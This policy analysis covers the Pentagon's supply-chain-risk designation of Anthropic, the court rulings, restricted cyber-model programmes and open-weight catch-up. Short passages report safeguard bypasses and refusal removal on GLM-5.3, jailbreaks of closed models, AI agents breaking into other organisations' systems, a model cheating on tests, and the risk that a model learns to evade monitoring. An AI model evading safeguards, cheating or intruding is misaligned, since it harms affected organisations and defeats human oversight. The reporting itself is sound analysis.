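In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic began discussing Claude's use on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and let the department, its contractors and its subcontractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Under an all-lawful-purposes clause like this, the supplier sets no limits beyond those in the law. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons.

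Dario Amodei negotiated by email with Emil Michael from early December to early March. He defended the limit on lethal autonomous warfare by arguing that Claude was not reliable enough to carry it out, given the harm a mistake could do. For the limit on surveillance, he mainly argued that AI makes things possible that existing law "was not written to address". He offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

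Michael gave a less friendly account of the talks in a court declaration. He recalled Anthropic's leaders telling him on 4 December that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the limits. An officer in the middle of an operation would have good reason to object. But Anthropic was offering exceptions to its own prohibitions, and Lin found no evidence that it had sought a say in any other operational decision.

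### The measures of February and March 2026

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, later described the meeting, and the government did not dispute her account. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable. But he said other suppliers had never raised such concerns and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he said, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits.

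On 26 February, Amodei publicly refused to give the Pentagon the access it wanted. He accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, but wrote that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree.

The next day, a little over an hour before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Read literally, this would have barred those companies from paying for Claude even for work unrelated to the military, such as their own accounting.

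Michael wrote a four-page memorandum on 2 March, and on 3 March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws. On the morning of 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and told him, "I think we are very close here."

Government lawyers later described a much narrower ban. The law firm Wiley reports in *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"* that they told Lin that, under one of the two designations, contractors could still use Claude in work for other customers, and could even use it under a general licence to write software for a Pentagon national security system. By then, more than 100 business customers had contacted Anthropic with doubts about dealing with it. The company estimated that the full measures would cost it at least half of its defence-related revenue and several billion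 dollars in 2026.

### Two laws and two courts

Anthropic had to sue twice, because Congress sends challenges under the newer law straight to the federal appeals court in Washington, known as the D.C. Circuit. The laws also define a supply-chain risk differently:

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What that person might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add unwanted functions, or otherwise subvert it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add unwanted functions, extract data, or otherwise manipulate it |
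| Court | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
| Ruling | For Anthropic on four of five claims, 27 August 2026 | For the Pentagon, 2 to 1, 25 September 2026 |

The older law is hard to apply to an American company that openly states its terms. Under the newer law, the government doesn't have to call its supplier an adversary. Anthropic argued that the government still had to show malice, and the words "sabotage" and "maliciously" give that reading some support.

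### Judge Lin's reasoning

Lin first considered the free speech claim. To win on it, Anthropic had to show that its public statements were a substantial reason for the measures. Lin found the evidence in the officials' statements. Hegseth had accused the company of "a master class in arrogance", and Michael had written in his memorandum that the risk grew when Anthropic behaved "in an increasingly hostile manner through the press".

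The government then had to prove that it would have done the same if Anthropic had refused the clause quietly. Lin concluded that it had not proved this. Anthropic had kept the same limits for two years without anyone calling it a risk. The government had also argued that Anthropic might secretly alter a future model whatever the contract allowed. Lin pointed out that, on this argument, Anthropic would have faced the measures even if it had signed.

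Lin's second ground was due process. The government normally has to warn a company and hear its side before damaging its reputation and taking away its right to compete for contracts. She compared the case to a 1971 Supreme Court ruling on a law that let officials post the names of heavy drinkers and forbid shops to sell them liquor.

A hearing might have changed the result for Anthropic. Michael had warned that the company could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, but Anthropic could have explained that a deployed model does not change. To alter it, the company must train a replacement, which the Pentagon tests before using.

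Lin also held that the designation broke the law Hegseth had cited. A legal analysis on Mondaq quotes her finding that officials never explained the "inferential leap" from criticising the Pentagon to poisoning a model. The law required Hegseth to find that no less intrusive measure was available, but the record mentioned none that he had considered. The government conceded that he had no authority to ban contractors from all business with Anthropic.

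Anthropic's fourth win was against eight agencies, including the Treasury and the State Department, that had stopped using its products, according to MeriTalk. It lost its claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers. Lin did not order the Pentagon to use Claude, and she wrote that it could choose any supplier. Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) reported that the government was likely to fight her ruling.

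Lin's strongest argument is that officials' actions did not match their stated fears. Officials who believed Anthropic might sabotage their weapons would not tell it the next day that a contract was close, or discuss using its newest cyber model, as the White House did in April. Her finding on motive is easier to dispute, because Anthropic was refusing the clause and criticising the Pentagon at the same time.

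### The D.C. Circuit's reasoning

*Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, found instead that the Pentagon had acted because of a contract term it considered essential, not because of Anthropic's support for regulating AI. They also found that the company had received prompt notice and a fair chance to object.

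Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had "ample support" for its conclusion about the security risk, citing Anthropic's role in training Claude and Claude's past refusals. As Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains, the majority rejected the argument that the law required a finding of malice.

Katsas was describing refusals that Anthropic trains into Claude, which are a different sort of limit from the two contract terms that caused the dispute. A contract term binds the customer, while a trained refusal changes what the model will do. Deleting the term would not remove the refusal, and a supplier that accepts every lawful use may still deliver a model that declines some of them. The Pentagon therefore has to test for refusals whatever the contract allows. The best-known example in the record had little to do with war and involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using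 the ordinary commercial model.

Both judges had signalled their view in May. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) quotes Katsas telling the lawyers to forget the "crazy rhetoric" and the fear of a kill switch, because the Pentagon still faced an unpredictable model. Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Lin had answered this better by noting the government's concession that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model. Unpredictability therefore can't explain why the Pentagon excluded only Anthropic.

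The majority's deference to the executive probably mattered more. Katsas wrote that "it is the President and the Secretary of War who must determine" how to balance competing risks. The court had refused to suspend the designation in April after weighing one company's financial losses against having judges manage the military's AI supply in wartime.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, she disagreed with the majority over whether Anthropic met the law's definition of a supply-chain risk. The summary states that she argued Anthropic did meet it, but this is probably a misprint for "did not", since she voted against the majority and had sharply criticised Hegseth's decision in May.

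The two rulings are partly compatible because Lin considered Trump's and Hegseth's public orders along with the designation, while the D.C. Circuit reviewed only the exclusion from Pentagon procurement under the other law. But they are hard to reconcile on motive, because Hegseth made both designations on the same day over the same dispute.

Freedom Bunker quotes Michael as telling CNBC on 20 November that Anthropic is a supply-chain risk "just because" it won't do what the Pentagon needs in its terms of service. That supports Katsas's view that the dispute was about a contract, but also Anthropic's view that nobody really suspects it of sabotage. Michael's examples of what Anthropic forbids, battlefield management and weapons development, are broader than the two limits in Lin's order.

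### The request for a rehearing

On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to reconsider its ruling, either with the same three judges or with the full court. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes Anthropic's main objection, that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even without evidence of hostility or bad motive. Anthropic also argued that Hegseth had not given it the notice and chance to respond that Congress required.

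Foretek (2026) reported on 10 November, in *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight*, that the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, had filed a brief against a rehearing. The administration filed its own opposition on 18 November, which, according to Foretek (2026), argued that the case raises no legal questions of wide significance.

That is difficult to accept, given how many companies sell the government software they could in theory alter. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to take the case. He cites three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that had favoured the executive, though these don't show how often it refuses requests to rehear a case. No decision seems to have followed by early December, so the Pentagon's exclusion of Claude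 remains in force.

### What the other suppliers agreed to

OpenAI's July principles exclude mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions. These exclusions are much like the limits the Pentagon refused to accept from Anthropic. Yet OpenAI was also among the eight companies that agreed to "lawful operational use" in May.

Both statements can be true. The Pentagon may have summarised eight agreements in a phrase that leaves out their exceptions. It may also believe that law or its own policy already forbids everything on OpenAI's list, so the exclusions add no new restrictions. In that case, the protection depends largely on whether the contract fixes the rules as they stood at signing or adopts later changes. If it adopts later changes, the Pentagon could remove the protection by rewriting a directive.

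The wording is also open to interpretation. A model that turns an officer's spoken order into instructions for a drone swarm may or may not be "directing" a weapon. A decision may no longer count as automated if a person approves it after a ten-second look. The contract would need to specify who settles such questions, but much of it is still secret.

OpenAI agreed its amendment for classified networks on 27 February, the day the Pentagon broke with Anthropic. Either OpenAI's terms leave the Pentagon with the final say in a way that Anthropic's did not, or the limits themselves were never the main obstacle, which would strengthen Lin's finding of retaliation. Amodei believed the first explanation. In a leaked internal memorandum, he called the safety layer in OpenAI's deal "safety theater", but he was writing about a rival hours after losing his own contract.

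OpenAI also describes a more modest role for itself, saying that companies should "help inform those decisions, not make them alone", as quoted by Broadband Breakfast. A company with that view can still insist on a contractual limit, but it seems less likely to refuse a deal over one.

Google and SpaceX, which owns xAI, also signed up in May, but the contract papers released so far don't show whether either company kept its own limits on classified work. Hegseth told Amodei in February that other suppliers had never raised Anthropic's concerns, but he was trying to win a negotiation. Some employees of OpenAI and Google did share those concerns and, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic in March.

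### What "lawful" means for purchased data

An all-lawful-purposes clause protects people only as well as the law does, and American law on purchased data has a large gap. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that the Fourth Amendment generally requires police to get a warrant before obtaining a week or more of a person's location records from a phone company. The Court did not decide whether an agency needs a warrant to buy similar records from a data broker, which collects them from phone apps and advertising systems.

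Federal agencies have generally concluded that they don't need a warrant for commercially available data. The Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress in January 2021 that it did not read *Carpenter* as requiring one. The agency did require special permission to search location data from phones in the United States, which it had granted five times in two and a half years, but that was an internal rule. Executive Order 12333 and the Pentagon's intelligence manual also restrict what its intelligence units may collect and keep about Americans, but the executive branch can change both without a vote in Congress.

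Phone and internet companies generally may not give the government customers' records without a legal demand. That rule mostly does not cover data brokers. In April 2024 the House of Representatives voted 219 to 199 to stop agencies from buying data they would otherwise need a warrant or court order to obtain, but the Senate did not pass the bill.

For years, a shortage of analysts gave people some protection from government surveillance. An agency could buy location data for a million phones but had enough staff to study only a few of their owners. A capable model could connect each person's movements with purchases, social media posts and public records, then write a profile of everyone in the database. Each record might be lawful to buy, and no statute clearly forbids combining them. This is the best argument for Anthropic's limit on surveillance. But nothing in Lin's account of the negotiations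 suggests that the Pentagon was planning such a programme.

### Who should decide?

The case for letting the state decide is that voters can remove a president but not a company's chief executive. A company that limits military operations is making a decision for the public on its own private authority, and its next owner may decide differently. A refusal at the wrong moment could also lead to deaths. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when an essential supplier keeps control over lawful military uses.

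This argument is strong against a supplier that can intervene during an operation, but Anthropic could not do that. It stated its limits in advance, and a customer that signs such a contract gives up some uses of one product but keeps command of its forces. Michael's memorandum also mentions that an Anthropic executive questioned Claude's use in a military operation, which understandably alarmed the Pentagon. But Michael identified nothing the company did to stop the operation, and Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection.

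Developers also have some claim to know where their products fail. Amodei told Michael in January that his proposals came from Anthropic's understanding of its models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes". The evidence supported him on autonomous weapons, since nobody has shown publicly that a frontier model can reliably choose targets. But a limit based on reliability should change as models improve, and the Pentagon can run tests on classified missions that a developer never sees. Expertise counts for less on surveillance, where the main objection would remain even if Claude worked perfectly. Anthropic was making a political and moral judgment there, and building a model gives a company no special authority to make one.

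Freedom of contract lets Anthropic decline the terms and the Pentagon buy elsewhere. Both accepted this in principle, and Lin's ruling leaves it intact. It works less well as a solution when only a few companies make frontier models and the Pentagon needs seven months to replace one, and it stops working if a supplier that refuses also loses its other customers. A company can bargain honestly if it expects to lose only a contract. If it expects an attack on its whole business, it will probably sign and keep quiet about its model's weaknesses, and the Pentagon would lose warnings it needs.

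On the public evidence, the Pentagon was entitled to stop buying Claude, but it has disclosed nothing that justified trying to cut Anthropic off from its other customers. Neither side is well placed to settle the underlying questions about surveillance and autonomous force, because contracts bind one supplier at a time and are mostly secret, and the executive interprets the limits on its own power. Congress could write rules that apply to every supplier and to the Pentagon itself.

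### What Congress has proposed

In October, Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, introduced the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act, which would give the Pentagon more information about its suppliers (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). The bill would apply to companies with Pentagon AI deals worth at least $100 million, subject to other conditions. The defence secretary would have 180 days to issue the reporting rules.

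Companies would have to report who can access their model weights, how they protect the weights, and when a model has evaded safeguards or acted without instructions. They would have 72 hours to report a national security incident, such as stolen weights, and seven days to report a serious vulnerability or worrying model behaviour after finding that it was material. At least every 90 days, they would have to certify that their earlier information was still accurate and complete.

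These duties would have been useful in the summer of 2026, when developers' agents broke into other organisations' systems. But they concern what the Pentagon knows about a developer, and reports from suppliers would not settle what it may do with a model, which was the subject of its dispute with Anthropic. All four of the 2025 awards would pass the $100 million threshold if it refers to a contract's ceiling, but some might not if it refers to money spent.

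Congress usually legislates on military AI through the annual defence bill. In the act for fiscal year 2025, it declared that AI should not compromise the principle that people must take positive action to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. In the act for 2026, it told the Pentagon to set up a team to develop a standard way of assessing AI models. The nuclear provision shows that Congress can state a limit on use in a few lines, but it is a declaration of policy, which is weaker than an enforceable ban.

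The bill for 2027 was still unfinished in early December. Drafts included the proposed command for autonomous warfare and a requirement to release the findings on the school strike at Minab. OpenAI has said that it supports legislation on the highest-risk military uses of AI. A law that applied the exclusions in OpenAI's principles to every supplier would test that support, and the next company would not have to win those exclusions in a private negotiation.

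## What happens to openness when a model matters to national security?

The contracts that govern military use of AI are mostly secret, and the most capable models are becoming harder for outsiders to use and study. But "openness" can mean several things, and a developer can reduce one kind of openness without changing another.

### Four kinds of openness

Access determines who can use a model and on what conditions. Outsiders can learn from published research how a developer built the model or what its staff discovered with it. Published test results show people what the model can do, even if they aren't allowed to use it. Open weights let anyone run, alter and share a copy.

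Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic's strongest model for cybersecurity, is available only to vetted organisations, but its test scores are public. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that the model scored 89.6% on a test of rediscovering known software flaws. Anthropic also sells the same underlying model more widely as Claude Fable 5.2, with safeguards that block or limit dangerous work, so more customers can use the model without full access to its abilities.

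Open weights don't guarantee open research either. Mozilla, the non-profit behind Firefox, counted 16 notable open-weight releases, none of which came with the training data details that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires, according to *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* in Tom's Hardware. People can run and alter these models without knowing what data they were trained on.

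### Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and launched Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access to the model for defensive work. The company named 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and admitted more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. These other organisations could scan open-source code as well as their own systems, according to Fortune (2026).

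On 2 June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, including some in power, water and healthcare (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). It chose them based on how much damage an attack on their code could do, and estimated that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access. The new members included Samsung and NATO, according to a Financial Times report cited by 9to5Mac (2026).

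Security teams can now apply for access through a Cyber Verification Program. By default, Anthropic keeps data from Mythos models for 30 days to look for misuse. This is reasonable for such a model, but a bank or a foreign ministry may be reluctant to leave a record of its weaknesses with a supplier. Some existing customers can keep an arrangement under which Anthropic retains nothing.

### OpenAI's Daybreak

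OpenAI announced its own cyber defence programme, Daybreak, on 12 May. It built on an earlier scheme that reserved certain models for selected organisations, according to *OpenAI Brings Frontier AI Models to Cyber Defence With Daybreak* (Turner, 2026). By the next month, more than 30 open-source projects, including Python and cURL, had agreed to join a related effort to fix flaws in widely used code, ITPro reported.

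In August OpenAI divided Daybreak into two tiers. Morris explains in *Daybreak Blue and Red Give Defenders New Access to Frontier AI* that Blue offers GPT-5.6 Sol with safeguards adjusted for authorised security work. Red offers specialised models for riskier research, including GPT-5.6-Cyber, which handles requests that general-purpose models often refuse, such as writing exploits.

OpenAI relies more on intermediaries than Anthropic did at first. CyberScoop's *OpenAI says Daybreak will expand to offer specialized cyber services* counted 16 large security vendors among OpenAI's new partners. A company applies to OpenAI, which reviews the application and then helps it build and test a product, including the safeguards. A hospital that buys the product can benefit from the model without applying itself, but only through the uses the vendor has built in.

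In September OpenAI promised $1 billion in subsidised access, training and support over six months. Mboizi (2026), in *OpenAI Commits $1B to Put Daybreak AI in Defenders’ Hands*, reports that defenders short of resources would have priority. Much of that sum is presumably OpenAI's own services, valued at its own prices, so it is a poor measure of how much help defenders will receive.

### What the excluded organisations lost

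Anthropic estimated in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools. Its roughly 200 partners made up at most about one in a thousand of them.

Many of the others still benefited. Glasswing's partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by then, and when a partner fixes a flaw in an operating system, everyone who installs the update is safer. But no partner was going to check software that a small organisation had written for itself, such as a clinic's booking program.

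Excluded defenders could also use weaker models. The Decoder reports that the security company AISLE gave eight models the section of code containing a flaw that Anthropic had showcased, and all eight found it. Spotting a mistake in a few lines that somebody has already picked out is much easier than finding one in a whole operating system, so the result shows that these models could help a defender who knew where to look, but not that they could have replaced Mythos Preview.

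Small security companies were also at a commercial disadvantage, because larger competitors such as CrowdStrike could offer customers the benefits of a model that the small companies couldn't buy at any price. Restricted release can strengthen dominant companies even if the developer chooses its partners entirely on security grounds.

Foreign governments depended first on Anthropic's choices and then on Washington's. When the export controls of June 2026 took Mythos 5 off the market, partners abroad had no say in when it would return. When Anthropic announced that access was back, it mentioned only "a set of US organizations". Hickok argues that few foreign businesses will rely heavily on models "which can be unplugged overnight".

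### How much time does restriction buy?

Keeping a model from the public helps defenders only until attackers can get a similar one elsewhere. AISI measured a lag of 4 to 7 months for open-weight models, which implied that equivalents of Mythos Preview would arrive between August and November. The lag depended on the test. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, performed like a February model on short tasks but like one from the previous November on simulated networks.

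Other forecasts were similar or slower. In June, AISI official Andrew Strait said the lag might be five to seven months (Figueiredo, 2026, *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models*). Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, which would have been December at the earliest.

On one test, an equivalent arrived in August. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August but delayed the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). On ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known flaws in the Chrome browser's engine into working exploits, GLM-5.3 did almost as well as Mythos Preview. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, reports both scores. The results for the simulated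 32-step network, described earlier, are less close:

| Open-weight model | Test | Its result | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (June) | 32-step network | 11 steps on average | 22 steps on average |
| Kimi K3 (July) | 32-step network | 17 steps on average; finished 1 of 10 attempts | 22 steps on average; finished 3 of 10 attempts |
| GLM-5.3 (August) | ExploitBench | 50 successes in 410 attempts | 56 successes in 410 attempts |

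The difference on ExploitBench is about 1.5 percentage points, which could easily be chance. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) concluded in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that models comparable to Mythos Preview "have now arrived". They work for Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in describing an open-weight rival as dangerous, but they were also acknowledging that their company's lead had ended.

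Broader evidence suggests a longer lag. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses an index from the research organisation Epoch AI that combines many cyber tests. On that index, GLM-5.3 scored where the best closed models had stood six to seven months before August, in January or February, before Mythos Preview appeared. Writing an exploit for a known flaw is also only part of an attack, whereas AISI's April test required a model to take over an entire network. The security company Irregular recorded some successful multistage attacks by GLM-5.3, but Pogorelec's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that the model also broke instructions in separate tests.

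Restricting Mythos Preview therefore seems to have delayed wide access to its level of skill at writing exploits by a little under five months, the time open-weight models took to catch up. The delay may be longer for carrying out whole attacks.

This estimate depends heavily on which test is used. As early as June, two security evaluations put GLM-5.2 level with leading American models at investigating attacks and finding flaws, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). The estimate assumes, despite AISI's warning, that open developers can reproduce a large jump as quickly as a small improvement. It also counts from the date a closed model becomes public, although the company may already have had the model for months.

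Attackers could also get such a model without open weights. A hostile state might build or steal one. Another closed developer may catch up, as OpenAI did within weeks when GPT-5.5 became the second model to finish AISI's network attack, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Attackers could then use that developer's model if they got around its safeguards.

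Restriction may lengthen the lag. Some developers train models on the outputs of a stronger one, a method called distillation. White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused the Chinese company Moonshot AI of doing this with Anthropic's Fable to improve Kimi K3. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation could explain Kimi K3's weak cyber scores, because Anthropic's filters block the most useful answers about attacks. That is plausible but unproven, and GLM-5.3's better result a few weeks later suggests that a developer can improve by another route.

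### Were those months useful?

A head start helps defenders only if their fixes reach users. Mozilla publishes the code for a security fix before it sends the update to Firefox users. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes an experiment in which GLM-5.3 worked backwards from such fixes to attack six recent versions of Firefox. With about $1,000 of computing, the model built a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer.

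Open-source projects let anyone inspect a change before users receive it, which helps honest reviewers find mistakes. If attackers can turn a fix into an exploit within hours, maintainers may have to either hide security fixes until the update is ready or ship updates much faster. Shipping faster preserves more openness but leaves less time for testing.

Some people doubt that the delay mattered much. Nathan Lambert, who writes the AI newsletter Interconnects, argued in early autumn that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos Preview's weights had leaked in April. GLM-5.3 had been available for over a month, and he saw little public evidence of change. A rush of critical vulnerabilities followed in late October, including the PHP flaws, and some people called it "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stood by his argument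 but admitted he was nervous about it.

A quiet month was weak evidence that open weights were safe, since attackers need time to prepare. The October rush of disclosed flaws is also weak evidence that they were dangerous, because the count doesn't show which models found the flaws or whether attackers or defenders were using those models.

### The military case for open weights

An army can run an open-weight model on a closed network without sending data to the developer. It can train the model further on secret material, and the developer can't withdraw or change the army's copy. After seven months of replacing Claude, the Pentagon has an obvious reason to value that control. It could also remove refusals that obstruct lawful military work, without asking a supplier to do it.

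Two of the companies in the May agreements, Reflection and Nvidia, make open models (Nvidia's are called Nemotron). Their inclusion suggests that the Pentagon wanted an alternative to models controlled by their developers. It is weaker evidence that anyone relies on these models, because the Pentagon's statement, as quoted by Telegraph India, did not name the products it would use from either company.

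Inspecting a model's weights is less useful than it sounds. An engineer can read source code line by line and find an instruction that shouldn't be there, but nobody can read billions of weights this way and be sure that a model has no hidden tendency to misbehave under certain conditions. Still, the Pentagon can test its own copy on secret missions as often as it likes, and know that the model won't change afterwards.

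Open models can also be difficult to run. Kimi K3's weights take up about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla's recommended set-up uses 64 or more AI chips. A large data centre can accommodate that, but a field post near the front cannot. The best open model that fits on one graphics processor scored 23 points below the leader on the general index Mozilla used. The strongest open-weight models in AISI's and CAISI's tests were also Chinese, and the Pentagon has good reason not to trust them with secret planning.

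### When adversaries have the same weights

An adversary can download a published model and use it to find flaws or plan attacks. It can also practise deceiving the American copy. If the Pentagon used a published model to read captured documents, for example, the adversary could try thousands of misleading documents on an identical model and plant the ones that worked. The Pentagon could make this harder by training its copy further, but some tricks would probably still work.

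Safeguards offer little protection once the weights are public. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get around GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated attempts. Kumari reports that they also altered the model to weaken its refusals while preserving most of its ordinary abilities. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that researchers also found hundreds of general ways around the safeguards of two closed models, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The developer of a closed model can fix it after such a discovery, but nobody can recall published weights.

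Defenders use the same models. The Next Web also reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help protect itself when OpenAI's agents broke in. A company outside programmes like Glasswing and Daybreak may benefit more from a capable model it can run without permission than from a better one it can't get.

Most of the military's reasons for wanting open weights would be met by having its own copy, which a developer could provide without publishing the model. A contract that allowed retraining and continued use after a dispute would remove most of the supplier's power to interrupt operations. Publication would add outside scrutiny and a larger pool of engineers who know the model.

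How much an adversary gains from an open-weight model also depends on what it already has. Now that GLM-5.3 is public, an American open-weight model with weaker cyber capabilities would add little to the danger. Publishing is much harder to justify when a model can do something that no downloadable model can, because the adversary gains a new ability and the release can't be undone.

### The confidential measures of August 2026

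Little is known about the safety measures that the White House discussed with developers in August. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reported on 5 August that the administration was working with companies on secret safety measures. Officials had shown companies the unpublished testing framework the day before. Large technology companies were suggesting ideas in order to keep receiving federal contracts, while members of Congress criticised the administration's approach as "ad-hoc".

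The measures may be part of the framework or separate from it, and no full list seems to be public. Developers know their systems best, so they should take part in discussing the measures. But a company with contracts at stake also has reason to propose measures it can meet cheaply. Outsiders can't tell how much this incentive affected the result without seeing what the companies proposed and what officials accepted.

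Secrecy has some benefits. A detailed public account of how a developer monitors its agents could help an intruder, or perhaps a future model that learns from it, avoid the monitoring. Companies may also admit failures more readily if competitors won't read about them.

Hickok points out that secrecy also keeps many security professionals at companies running critical infrastructure from knowing how the government has rated the models that could threaten them. She contrasts this with drug approvals, vehicle safety and environmental permits, where the government uses some mix of published criteria, public comment and records that courts or journalists can later examine. Drug regulators do this while protecting companies' trade secrets.

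The US government's public testing record is now stronger on Chinese models than on the latest American ones. CAISI has continued to publish findings on Chinese open-weight models, although the administration reportedly told it to stop issuing public assessments. NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* covers tests completed in July, and CAISI published an assessment of GLM-5.3 on 17 September. Publishing these makes sense because anyone can download the models and repeat the tests. For the latest American models, the British institute, AISI, is now the better public source. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) gave organisations around the world a reason to improve their defences.

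Published scores cannot fully replace what independent researchers have lost through restricted access. Epoch AI could run its Firefox experiment without a developer's permission because GLM-5.3's weights were public. But it had to judge Anthropic's claims about Mythos Preview by compiling evidence that others had released (*Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?*, 2026). AISI also notes that some safety research requires access to model weights. Developers could reduce this loss by giving outside researchers secure access and letting them publish unfavourable results.

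Much of this secrecy could also have a time limit. If a comparable open-weight model appears about five months after a closed one, hiding the closed model's general abilities protects little after that. Officials could release the overall test results once anyone can download a similar model, and keep test questions and unpatched flaws secret for longer.

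## Are AI firms becoming national infrastructure?

A useful test of whether a company is national infrastructure has four parts: whether others depend on it, whether they would struggle to replace it, whether the state protects it, and whether the state may command it. Frontier AI developers as a group go a long way towards meeting this test, though individual developers are easier to replace and the law on commanding them is unsettled. Governments also keep some details of AI models secret, as they have long done with power grids and telephone networks, because an enemy could use those details to do widespread damage, but secrecy alone doesn't make a company national infrastructure.

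### Dependence and replacement

A 2001 American law defines critical infrastructure as systems and assets so vital that losing them would have a "debilitating impact" on security, the economy, or public health or safety. Whether an AI model qualifies therefore depends on how much would stop working without it, and its number of users is only a rough guide.

Most of the available figures measure use. *The Invisible Backbone*, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation, a non-profit that wants AI designated critical infrastructure, cites a 2024 survey in which 64% of federal employees said they used AI several times a week or daily. In a 2025 survey, 51% of professional programmers said they used AI tools every day. But a civil servant whose chatbot fails can usually write the memo without it. Military dependence may be greater, since the Pentagon made Maven a "program of record" in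 2026, giving it a lasting place in the budget, and plans to build it into command systems across the armed forces. Nobody seems to have published a test of what would fail if the leading models went offline for a week, although the government could run one as an exercise.

A widely used product can also spread damage. In July 2025 an attacker inserted malicious instructions into the official version of Amazon Q Developer, a programming assistant with 964,000 installations. Only a syntax error stopped the instructions from running.

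The Pentagon needed seven months to replace Claude, although an ordinary business should find it fairly easy to replace one leading model with another. *AI #195*, a November 2026 newsletter by the commentator Zvi, puts OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra level with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on one general index and three points behind it on another.

Replacing the whole group would be much harder, and two competing models may share weak points. Americans for Responsible Innovation notes that most AI data centres have only short-term backup power, and that an attack on a specialised substation could take a data centre offline for months. A customer with contracts for two models is poorly protected if both run in the same data centre, so it should count the separate clouds and grid connections it relies on, as well as the developers.

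### Critical-infrastructure status

CISA's *Critical Infrastructure Sectors* lists the 16 sectors that the US government recognises, including chemicals, communications and dams. AI is not one of them, but AI developers arguably already belong to the information technology sector, which covers companies that make software and provide IT services. No official seems to have announced that a particular frontier developer is critical infrastructure in its own right.

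That could change without a new sector. CyberScoop's *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* describes ANCHOR-CI, a programme launched in July 2026 that lets CISA's director add individual companies to existing sectors.

Critical infrastructure status brings companies more help than obligation. The Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* describes confidential discussions between companies and officials, and centres that share information about risks. CyberScoop also lists incident response, security software and real-time intelligence about threats, often provided free. Companies' duties mostly come from other laws. For example, a 2022 act directs CISA to require many companies in these sectors to report serious cyber incidents within 72 hours.

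A 2015 law shields companies from certain lawsuits when they share data about threats, but it lapsed twice within a year, and in September Congress extended it only into early December, according to Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026). Industry groups had warned that another lapse would put the Gold Eagle clearinghouse at risk.

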